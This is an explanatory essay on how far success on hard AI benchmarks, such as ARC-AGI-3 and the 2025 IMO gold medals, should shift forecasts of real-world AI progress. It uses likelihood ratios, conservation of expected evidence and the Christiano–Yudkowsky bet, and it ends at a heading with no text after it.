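# What success on a hard AI benchmark says about real-world progress

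## What benchmarks measure and what forecasts are about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new system, and many people read the scores as hints about what AI will soon do outside the test, such as whose work it will take over or which scientific problems it will solve. People disagree about how much a good score should change expectations, and they argue about it again whenever a system passes a test that researchers had valued because systems kept failing it.

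OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. One of the tests it had taken was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the second set-up, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

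At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people will one day look back on about this time, and perhaps on this model, as the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. AGI loosely means AI that can do or learn whatever a person can. ARC Prize saw meaningful progress in the result but declined to call it AGI, pointing out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which the real world lacks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gathered less favorable reactions and noted that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a benchmark of workplace tasks. None of the people it quoted said that the score proves nothing about real-world work, though their doubts could easily lead to that view.

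### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, list four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with one portion for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their simplest example is MNIST, where the problem is to look at a small grey image of a handwritten digit and name the digit. To get a score, the tester runs the system on every item in the evaluation portion, marks each answer against the recorded one, and takes the average:

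average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ the i-th item, yᵢ its correct answer, n the number of items, and ℓ the marking rule. For MNIST the rule gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of wrong answers. Current methods get about 99.87% of the digits right, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

ARC-AGI-3 has a more elaborate marking rule, which counts how many moves a player needs as well as whether the player finishes. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. This baseline is a little harder to match than the average person's performance would be, since it leaves out people who failed that level.

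Freiesleben and Zezulka trace benchmarking to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder of early AI research, which had funded many grand promises. In 1966, for instance, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. By the late 1980s DARPA had turned to narrow, concrete problems with public training data and hidden evaluation data, so that it could check whether researchers were making progress. Benchmarks began as a way to avoid arguing about grand claims, but people now cite them as evidence for such claims.

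### Why a hard test stands in for something else

The target task is the achievement a forecast is about, such as running a company's accounts without staff or finding a new antibiotic, and a benchmark is a test that stands in for it. Nobody can score most target tasks today, because some lie in the future, some would take years and a great deal of money to try, and some have no agreed standard of success. The lack of an agreed standard is a serious problem for AGI. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how researchers turned to exam-like tests because they could not agree on what the goal was.

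So the builder of a test looks for a smaller task that people seem to need the ability for, that a computer can mark, and that current systems fail. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the first ARC puzzles this way in 2019, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. The solver sees a few small coloured grids, works out the hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test the ability to generalise from very little information to a new situation.

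A benchmark's difficulty leaves room for improvement to show. It also encourages a much less certain inference, that systems fail *because* they lack the ability being tested and so the first one to pass must have acquired it. A system can fail for some other reason, and it can later pass by a shortcut that does not carry over to the tasks the benchmark was meant to represent.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds its own benchmarks, describes the usual design of a hard reasoning test: text only, answers that are easy to grade, and tasks that an expert can do in several hours. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed this design with unusual care. Experts tried one another's questions to make sure that a physicist would struggle with the chemistry. But each of these design choices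 makes performance easier to measure by making the test somewhat less like real work, which seldom comes as a paragraph of text with one short correct answer.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who hears "Astra beat ARC-AGI-3" may come to believe three things, which need quite different support. The score claim is that the system passed this test. The ability claim is that it has the ability the test is named after, or the one its makers had in mind. The forecast is that some real-world target will be reached by a given date.

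A benchmark score also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and retry rules. The harness can matter more than the model's own settings. ARC Prize's Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it selected, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. On its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% under the Standard harness and 98.0% under the Provider Adapter. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. Both sets of results are genuine. The shared harness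 is the right one for comparing companies' models, and the harness customers will have is the right one for judging what they can get out of a product. Comparing 99.9% from one harness with 7.8% from the other is a mistake, which many news outlets made in September, including, by its own admission, TNW.

The first step in inferring an ability from a score is to establish that the system would do as well on new questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for expecting this: the questions are independent of the system, they are a random sample of their kind, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, violates the first condition and can let a system score highly with little of the ability being tested. To guard against it, Epoch AI puts the logs of its test runs behind a CAPTCHA, which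 is meant to stop automated programs from collecting the questions for training data.

Next, the performance has to hold up on other tests of the same ability. ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was for years the standard test in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who collected new photographs by the original method and found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, though the order of the models stayed the same. Other image datasets have also produced large drops in scores and stable rankings. Stable rankings are useful to engineers, who mainly want to know which of two methods is better. They help a forecaster less, because whether a system can take over a job depends on how good it is rather than on how it ranks against other systems.

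Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. ImageNet's marking rule gives the system five guesses and counts the answer as correct if any of them matches the label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" count as a mistake, although they are a more sensible description of a dog in a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of an interpretation of the score, not of the test. This seems right, because the same ImageNet result can be good evidence that one method beats another but poor evidence that a system recognises what is in a picture.

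Names can also obscure what a benchmark measures. The name of OpenAI's GDPval alludes to gross domestic product, but the benchmark consists of assignments from 44 occupations, and models do best on those that supply all the context, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Words like "intelligence" are even less precise. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that the word's meaning has shifted as systems succeeded at tasks once thought difficult, and that people who disagree about whether a system is intelligent are often judging different things, such as performance and efficiency.

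A forecast also needs a date. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference from benchmark scores, and none of them includes one. The date depends on costs, on how fast the remaining weaknesses go away, and on whether customers, regulators and laboratories can keep up. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two people who build benchmarks there disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Greg Burnham holds that a high score on GPQA still means that the system can answer self-contained graduate-level science questions, and that people who expected more were reading too much into it. Tom Adamczewski accepts some of the blame. He says that in 2020 he would have predicted far larger economic effects from a system that could answer such questions than actually followed, and he suspects that something about long, messy work is hard to capture in a benchmark. He also asks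 how closely a task must resemble those in a benchmark to count as similar. Burnham's advice not to read too much into a score is sound, but forecasters also need an answer to Adamczewski's question.

Expressing scores in human working time brings them closer to what forecasters want. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, a system has a two-hour time horizon at 50% if it completes half of the programming tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours and a smaller share of longer ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes such measurements. Working time is easier to relate to a job than a percentage is, but two hours of well-specified programming may have little in common with two hours of negotiating a contract.

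A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated within three months of Astra's launch. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all between 97% and 100% in November 2026. The same table lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, at 2.55%, so the test still separates strong systems from weak ones.

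### Goodhart's law

When people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. For example, a school's exam results may track how much its pupils learn as long as nobody is trying to raise the results directly. Once the school's funding depends on them, teachers find ways to raise marks without improving learning, and the results stop tracking how much pupils learn.

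Benchmarks became targets as soon as companies began to advertise with them. The industry's slang for the result is "benchmaxxing", which covers two practices. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word for developers prioritizing high scores while their models lag in the abilities behind them. The Stanford researchers whom Live Science cites in the Astra case used it for rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets until the score is good. Both practices produce scores that overstate a model's ability, but only the first changes the model itself.

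How much damage Goodhart's law does to a benchmark has to be measured case by case, and it is sometimes small. ImageNet still ranked models correctly after researchers had spent years tuning their methods to it. When Recht and colleagues tested models on new photographs, accuracy dropped, but it dropped less for the newest models. Those models should have had the largest drop if researchers had mostly been learning the quirks of the original photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of photographs.

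### Probability, odds and likelihood ratios

Forecasters express their confidence in a claim as a probability, a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. Odds express the same information as a ratio. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the claim is true against four that it is false. An update is a change in the probability someone gives to a claim after learning something new.

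How much a result should change our confidence in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a conference needs an interpreter and an applicant has passed a difficult written vocabulary exam. Nearly all good interpreters would pass, but so would some people who memorise word lists and cannot follow live speech. Passing is evidence of skill only to the extent that this second group passes less often. If both groups passed equally often, the ratio would be 1 and passing would be no evidence of skill, however hard the exam. A hard test therefore provides stronger evidence than an easy one only when it is hard for people who lack the ability.

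The same result has a different likelihood ratio for each claim that people attach to it. If a score bears on a forecast only through what it shows about some ability, the ratio for the forecast cannot be further from 1 than the ratio for the ability. It will usually be closer, because the target could be reached on time without the ability, and there are many ways it could be missed even with the ability. A score can also bear on a forecast in other ways. For example, investors who see an impressive result may fund more research, and the target may then be reached sooner even if the test measured nothing of interest.

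Three questions remain about a result like Astra's. The first is how far it should move a particular forecast. The second is whether someone may adopt a policy of blanket dismissal, deciding beforehand that no benchmark result will move a forecast until a system achieves the target task itself. The third is how employers, governments and laboratories, which often have to act before anyone knows what a result meant, should weigh a false alarm, where they treat a meaningless result as meaningful, against a missed warning, where they treat a meaningful one as meaningless.

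## How far one result should move a forecast

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of an update. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If H is a claim and E is a result, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. After E, the probability that H is true is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability that H is false is P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and gives the new odds of H, which are the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

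Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the claim that within five years AI systems will keep a company's accounts without staff. Before a new model takes a bookkeeping benchmark, she gives it a 60% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so her odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and her forecast rises from 20% to 33%.

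Much depends on the 0.3, as with the interpreters who only memorise word lists. If she had put it at 0.03, the ratio would have been 20 and her forecast would have risen to 83%. So two people can agree that a model did something remarkable and still change their forecasts by very different amounts.

Now suppose she also suspects contamination. She gives a 30% chance that the answers leaked into the training data, and a leak would guarantee a pass whether or not the target is near. The two probabilities become:

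- if the target is near: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72
- if it is not: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

The ratio falls to about 1.41, and her forecast rises only to 26%. Her doubt has cut the update by more than half. Even if she had thought a leak 90% likely, her forecast should have risen from 20% to about 20.5%. The ratio reaches 1, leaving her forecast at 20%, only when she is certain of the leak.

Once the model has passed, she should think that the answers probably leaked. A leak makes a pass certain, so the pass raises the chance of a leak from 30% to 54%. Her forecast should be 33% if nothing leaked and the original 20% if the answers did. Weighting these forecasts by their 46% and 54% chances gives 26% again, so her forecast should rise even though she thinks a leak is likely. If an audit later clears the model, she should go to 33%, and if it confirms the leak, she should go back to 20%.

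Other doubts work the same way. The model may have found a shortcut that is no use in real bookkeeping, or the testers may have been generous with time and retries. In each case, she has to estimate how likely the problem is and how much it would raise the chance of a pass in both kinds of world before she can decide how far to move the forecast.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster can also work out before a test how she will respond to each outcome. These responses constrain one another because her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks that outcome is. The theorem takes its name from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation.

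The proof takes two lines. Either H is true and E happens, or H is true and E does not happen, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

and by the definition of conditional probability

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the weighted average. Rearranging it gives a form that is easier to use:

(chance of a pass) × (rise after a pass) = (chance of a failure) × (fall after a failure)

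In the bookkeeping example without a leak, the overall chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. A pass would raise the forecast by 13.3 points. A failure, which has a chance of 0.64, would lower it by 7.5 points, to 12.5%. Multiplied by their chances, the rise and the fall both come to 4.8 points.

Anyone who would raise a forecast after a pass has to be willing to lower it after a failure. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, since witches try to appear virtuous. Spee noticed both arguments because he heard many cases, while someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one and might have found it reasonable.

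The theorem allows the rise and the fall to differ in size. A result that someone thinks unlikely can move her forecast a lot if it happens, while its absence should move it only a little. When a test may have leaked, a failure is more informative than a pass. The suspected leak raises the chance of a pass to 55%, and a pass then raises her forecast by only six points. A failure would still lower it to 12.5%, because a model that fails cannot have had the answers.

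### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Forecasters seldom write down in advance how a benchmark result would change their minds. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did so for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Strong contestants win bronze, silver or gold medals, and the score needed for each medal changes from year to year.

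In November 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, were looking for a concrete prediction about AI progress on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would be technically capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 16% or higher. Christiano started below 4%. After reading some past problems and looking up the medal thresholds, he moved to 8% for a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the year's hardest problem.

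In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) thought an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might go "from 25% to 40% or something like that".

In odds, 25% is 1:3 and 40% is 2:3, so moving from one to the other implies a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. Given his 8% for a gold medal by 2025, he must have put the chance of one at about 12.8% if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6.4% if it was not.

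Christiano did not state what he would conclude from a failure, but the theorem supplies it. If x is his probability after four contests without a gold medal, then

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

which gives x = 23.7%. A gold medal would have been worth fifteen points, and its absence only 1.3. This may look like bias in favour of exciting news, but it is what his expectations required. He was 92% sure that there would be no gold medal, so he had already allowed for most of what its absence could teach him. His figures were rough, as "or something like that" makes clear, and a different chance of gold would change the 23.7% a little.

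He also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by about 2.3. By the same arithmetic, the lack of a gold medal should have lowered his probability to about 28%.

The post also uses one bit to describe the credit Yudkowsky would earn by winning, which measures how much better his forecast did than Christiano's. Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgement. Without one, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who began by trusting both men equally would give Yudkowsky 67% of the weight after a gold medal and 48% without one.

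A commenter under Christiano's post thought this shift was far too large, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, whereas people want to know whose general picture of AI is right. As with the leak, the ratio moves towards 1 if the outcome may depend on something other than what we are interested in, such as whose guess about olympiad problems happened to be better.

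Christiano also listed questions on which a medal would be little evidence. One was whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because olympiad mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate. Another was whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, because few had invested in automated theorem proving. A medal could therefore be a bit of evidence about dates but almost none about the deeper disagreement that led to the bet.

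### The gold medals of July 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the standard of a silver medal. The programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog that people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and that some solutions took the systems up to three days.

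A year later both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores. Mowshowitz (2025) reports in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that each company's system solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both systems were language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs. OpenAI took part without the organisers and had three former medallists mark its proofs. According to Willison, only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on problem 6.

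The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned against comparing such results with each other or with students' results unless the companies had disclosed their methods in advance. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewords the questions, lets them work together, submits only their best attempt, and quietly withdraws if nobody succeeds. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then reach gold. Mowshowitz replied that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of this help. His reply answers Tao's concern if the question is whether the systems can do mathematics that very few people can do, but not if it is how Google compares with OpenAI. It also doesn't address quiet withdrawal. If companies can hide their failures, the results they announce are more likely to be successes, whatever the general state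 of the technology.

Christiano had tried to guard against much of this. Before the contest, he explained when he would concede the bet on the page of a prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025, spend no more than four and a half hours on each day's problems, and give a complete proof for each problem it counted as solved. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. According to a comment under his 2022 post, the market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

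So Yudkowsky won on the medal. But no system solved the hardest problem, and Christiano had given a 4% chance that one would. He had written in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problems would move him in the same direction but somewhat less. The rise from 25% to 40% was therefore more than he had committed to for this outcome.

Another commenter had foreseen something close to this case. He had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputedly harder than the IMO. He argued that the first five problems of the 2015 IMO were the kinds a dedicated program might grind through, so it could score 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth, a combinatorics problem. In 2025 the systems also scored 35 and failed to solve the sixth problem, which was again in combinatorics, but they were general language models rather than dedicated solvers.

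### Surprise and fame

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about AI progress. The argument rests on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50, a level he calls brutal. A normal IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other year had five of its six problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50.

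Earlier systems had solved harder problems than these five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries and used a procedure to pick its best attempt for each one. The results therefore put the new systems' ability somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, where informed observers would have put it the day before the contest. Solving a moderately hard problem that needed an original idea would have been more informative, but the contest had no such problem.

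Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. Problem 3, the hardest of the five by Chen's rating, can be solved by repeatedly trying the obvious next step, and the systems solved it much as people do. In problem 1, a student who sees the right geometrical point can reduce the general case to a small one in a sentence, but the systems needed paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they lack spatial intuition. The author acknowledges one real advance, in reliability. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and no computer could check these proofs automatically, but all five were free of logical gaps. He also concedes that the medal should change the mind of anyone who did not know what earlier systems could do.

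By Bayes' rule, the probability of a claim H after a result E is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Since P(E | H) cannot be more than 1, a result that someone expected with probability p can multiply their probability for the claim by at most 1/p. For Christiano in 2022, p was 8% and the limit was 12.5, which allowed a large update. Someone who had come to expect a gold medal with 90% confidence could have raised a 25% probability to at most 28%.

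An article that Epoch AI published before the contest came close to making this point. The discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes the article's author, who gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and said it might win by grinding through an easy set of problems, which would make headlines without being much of an update. If the chance of gold was 70%, winning it could raise the probability of any other forecast by a factor of at most 1.43.

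Christiano's numbers show where the rest of the update went. Suppose his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would be 40% after a gold medal and 23.7% after none, and that no other news affects it. Conservation of expected evidence then fixes what it should be beforehand, for any chance of gold:

| Chance of gold before the result | Forecast before the result | Rise if gold | Fall if no gold |
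|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Christiano in 2022) | 25% | 15 points | 1.3 points |
| 45% (market shortly before the results) | 31% | 9 points | 7.3 points |
| 85% (market some months earlier) | 37.6% | 2.4 points | 13.9 points |

The 45% and 85% are prices at which people traded on the Manifold market. Someone who had followed AlphaProof's silver medal and the rapid improvement of language models would have moved part of the way to 40% before July 2025, though their total change since 2022 could still be as large as Christiano had said. Someone who had ignored the subject since 2022 would have had to make the whole change at once, and would have been right to find the news dramatic.

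The table also shows a small inconsistency in what Christiano wrote. He gave a bronze or silver medal a probability of perhaps 20% and said it would lead to none of these updates. But if silver makes gold more likely, and gold would raise the forecast, then silver should raise it too, unless it also changes what a later gold would mean. If the 2024 silver had raised his probability of gold to 50%, his forecast for transformative AI should already have risen from 25% to about 32%.

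### Whether the date was evidence

Cole Wyeth, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the headline result was obviously going to happen and gave no one who was paying attention a reason to change their views. Garrett Baker replied that when a result arrives is evidence even for people who were sure it would come. He added that OpenAI's result also surprised him because he had expected Google DeepMind to be first.

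Baker is right about the logic, and forecasts with dates depend on it. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a language model will win gold by 2028. She thinks this has a 0.6 chance of happening by July 2025 if progress is fast and a 0.3 chance if progress is slow. A gold medal in July 2025 then doubles her odds on fast progress, even though she was always certain that a model would win one. The market price of 45% also shows that many people who followed the question closely enough to bet on it did not regard gold in 2025 as obvious.

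Epoch AI's findings weaken this reply. The date of the first gold medal depended partly on how fast AI was improving and partly on which problems the organisers chose. With an ordinary set of problems, two of them hard, the same systems might have won silver, and the first gold would have come in a later year. Once we know that the set was easy, we have to ask how likely gold was on *this* set under fast and slow progress. If the probabilities are, say, 0.9 and 0.75, the ratio is 1.2 instead of 2. The two medals together are also not much stronger evidence than one, because both systems faced the same easy problems and failed on the same hard one. Multiplying a ratio for Google by a ratio for OpenAI would count the luck of an easy set twice.

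The kind of system that won is a better reason to think the event was informative. In *TheBayesian's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forecaster TheBayesian (2025) was not surprised that Google won gold, because the systems of 2024 might well have done so on such easy problems. But he was surprised that a general reasoning model of the kind OpenAI described did too. Google's winning system was also a general language model, though Google had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some hints on how to approach the IMO. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who had warned before the contest that people should look beyond the medal, admitted that he had not expected language models to become this good at proofs so soon.

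How much weight OpenAI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) deserves depends on whether the company described its methods accurately. OpenAI said that it had done very little work specific to the IMO and that its methods should improve the model's reasoning in other fields. The researcher Gary Marcus objected at the time that nobody outside the company had seen direct evidence of such generality. If OpenAI's description was accurate, the result was evidence about work where answers are hard to check, including much professional work, but if the company had trained the model intensively for olympiad proofs, the result was mainly evidence about those proofs. The score of 35 points is equally likely in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is true, though tests of the same model on other kinds of work could be.

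## The case against dismissing every result

Most benchmark results come with some reason to discount them. The problems were easy that year, or the harness helped, or nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model. Someone who has seen this often enough may stop judging results one at a time and decide to change a forecast only when a system does the real job. This policy, blanket dismissal, saves effort and protects against hype. The case against it has four steps:

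1. Until a system reaches a target, all evidence about how near the target is comes from something other than the target.
2. Blanket dismissal gives every such piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.
3. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them where they were.
4. So no result can move the forecast until a system has reached the target, and by then nobody needs the forecast.

The second step is a strong claim, because the policy requires a ratio of exactly 1 even for tests that nobody has written yet. In the bookkeeping example, the ratio was still slightly above 1 when the suspected chance of a leak was 90%.

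The argument applies fully only to someone who ignores all evidence short of the target itself. Someone who ignores benchmarks but tracks how many firms cut their accounting staff can still update their forecast, though they need to explain why they count that indirect evidence but not benchmark results.

A forecast with a deadline also changes as time passes, and a forecaster who dismisses every benchmark result can only lower it. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AI systems will keep a company's accounts without staff within five years, spread evenly at 4% a year. If four years pass without it happening, the chance for the fifth is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%. She is right to lower her forecast for the years that have passed. But if she has ignored every test and the event comes in the fifth year, her forecast will be at its lowest just before it happens.

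A position like this can be falsified, but not in advance. Critics tend to call it unfalsifiable, which isn't quite accurate. It resembles the claim of a man who says the river won't reach his kitchen this week and refuses to look at the gauges upstream. Water on the kitchen floor would refute him, but nothing he is willing to look at could warn him. A high reading upstream wouldn't prove him wrong, since rivers sometimes fall again, but it would be evidence against him because high readings are more common before floods than at other times.

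### Counting failures but not successes

People who dismiss successes often take failures seriously. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay on when critics of AI may fairly raise the bar, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 a few months before Astra's launch. Someone could reasonably have cited that score as a sign that AI was still far from general intelligence. Anyone who did would have to count Astra's much higher score as a sign of progress toward it.

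The chances of a pass and a failure add up to 1, so if a failure is more likely when the target is far away than when it is near, a pass must be more likely when the target is near. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then above 1.

A commenter on *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models*, a 2017 post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that if neither successes nor failures change someone's AGI forecast, no result can test their view. If only failures change it, they violate conservation of expected evidence. The commenter also distrusts anyone who responds to a feat by concluding that the problem was easier than it looked, since people can say that about every feat. But some problems really are easier than they looked, so the claim needs checking case by case.

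As with Christiano's medal, a pass and a failure can shift a forecast by different amounts. Suppose a sceptic thinks a system would pass a test with 90% probability if the target is near and 60% if it is far. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 20% forecast that the target is near to 27%. A failure has a ratio of 1/4 and lowers the forecast to 6%. A sceptic who treats the test as a minimum requirement can therefore take failures much more seriously than passes without being inconsistent, provided passes still count for something.

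### How small updates add up

A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises a 20% forecast to 21.6%, a change most people would ignore. Ten independent results of this kind have a combined ratio of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and raise the forecast to 39%, but someone who rounds each ratio down to 1 is still at 20%.

But benchmarks are rarely independent. The correct calculation multiplies the ratios for all the results, with each ratio calculated *given the results before it*, so a test that just repeats an earlier one has a ratio of 1. If the ten tests are really five slightly different versions of each of two tests, the combined ratio is only 1.21, and the forecast rises to 23%.

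A shared cause can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose there is a 30% chance, whether the target is near or far, that the developer trained the model on questions like those in ten tests, in which case it passes all ten. Without that training, it passes each test independently, with a 55% chance if the target is near and a 50% chance if it is far. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 in favor of the target being near. Ten passes have a combined ratio of only about 1.004, because a perfect record almost certainly comes from the special training.

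Nine passes and one failure rule out the special training as an explanation, and the ratio is about 2.1. The numbers depend on my assumption that the training guarantees a pass, but they show why a long row of successes can be weak evidence when one uninteresting explanation covers them all. Someone who dismisses every result would treat the perfect record and the imperfect one the same, although the second should raise a 20% forecast to 35%.

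### The missing fire alarm

The best-known essay against waiting for a decisive sign is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts from an experiment, published by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when seated with two actors pretending not to care.

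Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence of a fire but didn't want to look panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI before it existed. There might be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but people would always be able to dispute it.

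The essay is therefore about a lack of agreement more than a lack of evidence. Yudkowsky did let results change his mind, and he judged the results of two game-playing systems by how the systems worked. He thought Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had mostly shown that a machine can play chess without general techniques. He learned more from AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, because its designers had applied fairly general methods to one game.

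In one respect, Yudkowsky himself comes close to dismissing every result. He expected that after each breakthrough people would still not know how many more were needed for AGI, and would be in "pretty much the same epistemic state as before". If he is right, we can learn very little from benchmark results about when AGI will arrive. But he concluded that people should start work on AI safety immediately instead of waiting for better evidence, whereas most people who dismiss benchmark results conclude that there is no hurry.

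Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, disagrees with this part of Yudkowsky's argument. She expects evidence and public discussion to keep developing until AGI arrives, so people can choose when to act. She also doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people seated among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks groups usually escape danger because some people speak up early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. Her account is more consistent than Yudkowsky's with how small updates add up, because ten results can move a forecast a long way even if each is open to dispute.

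### The question to the panel

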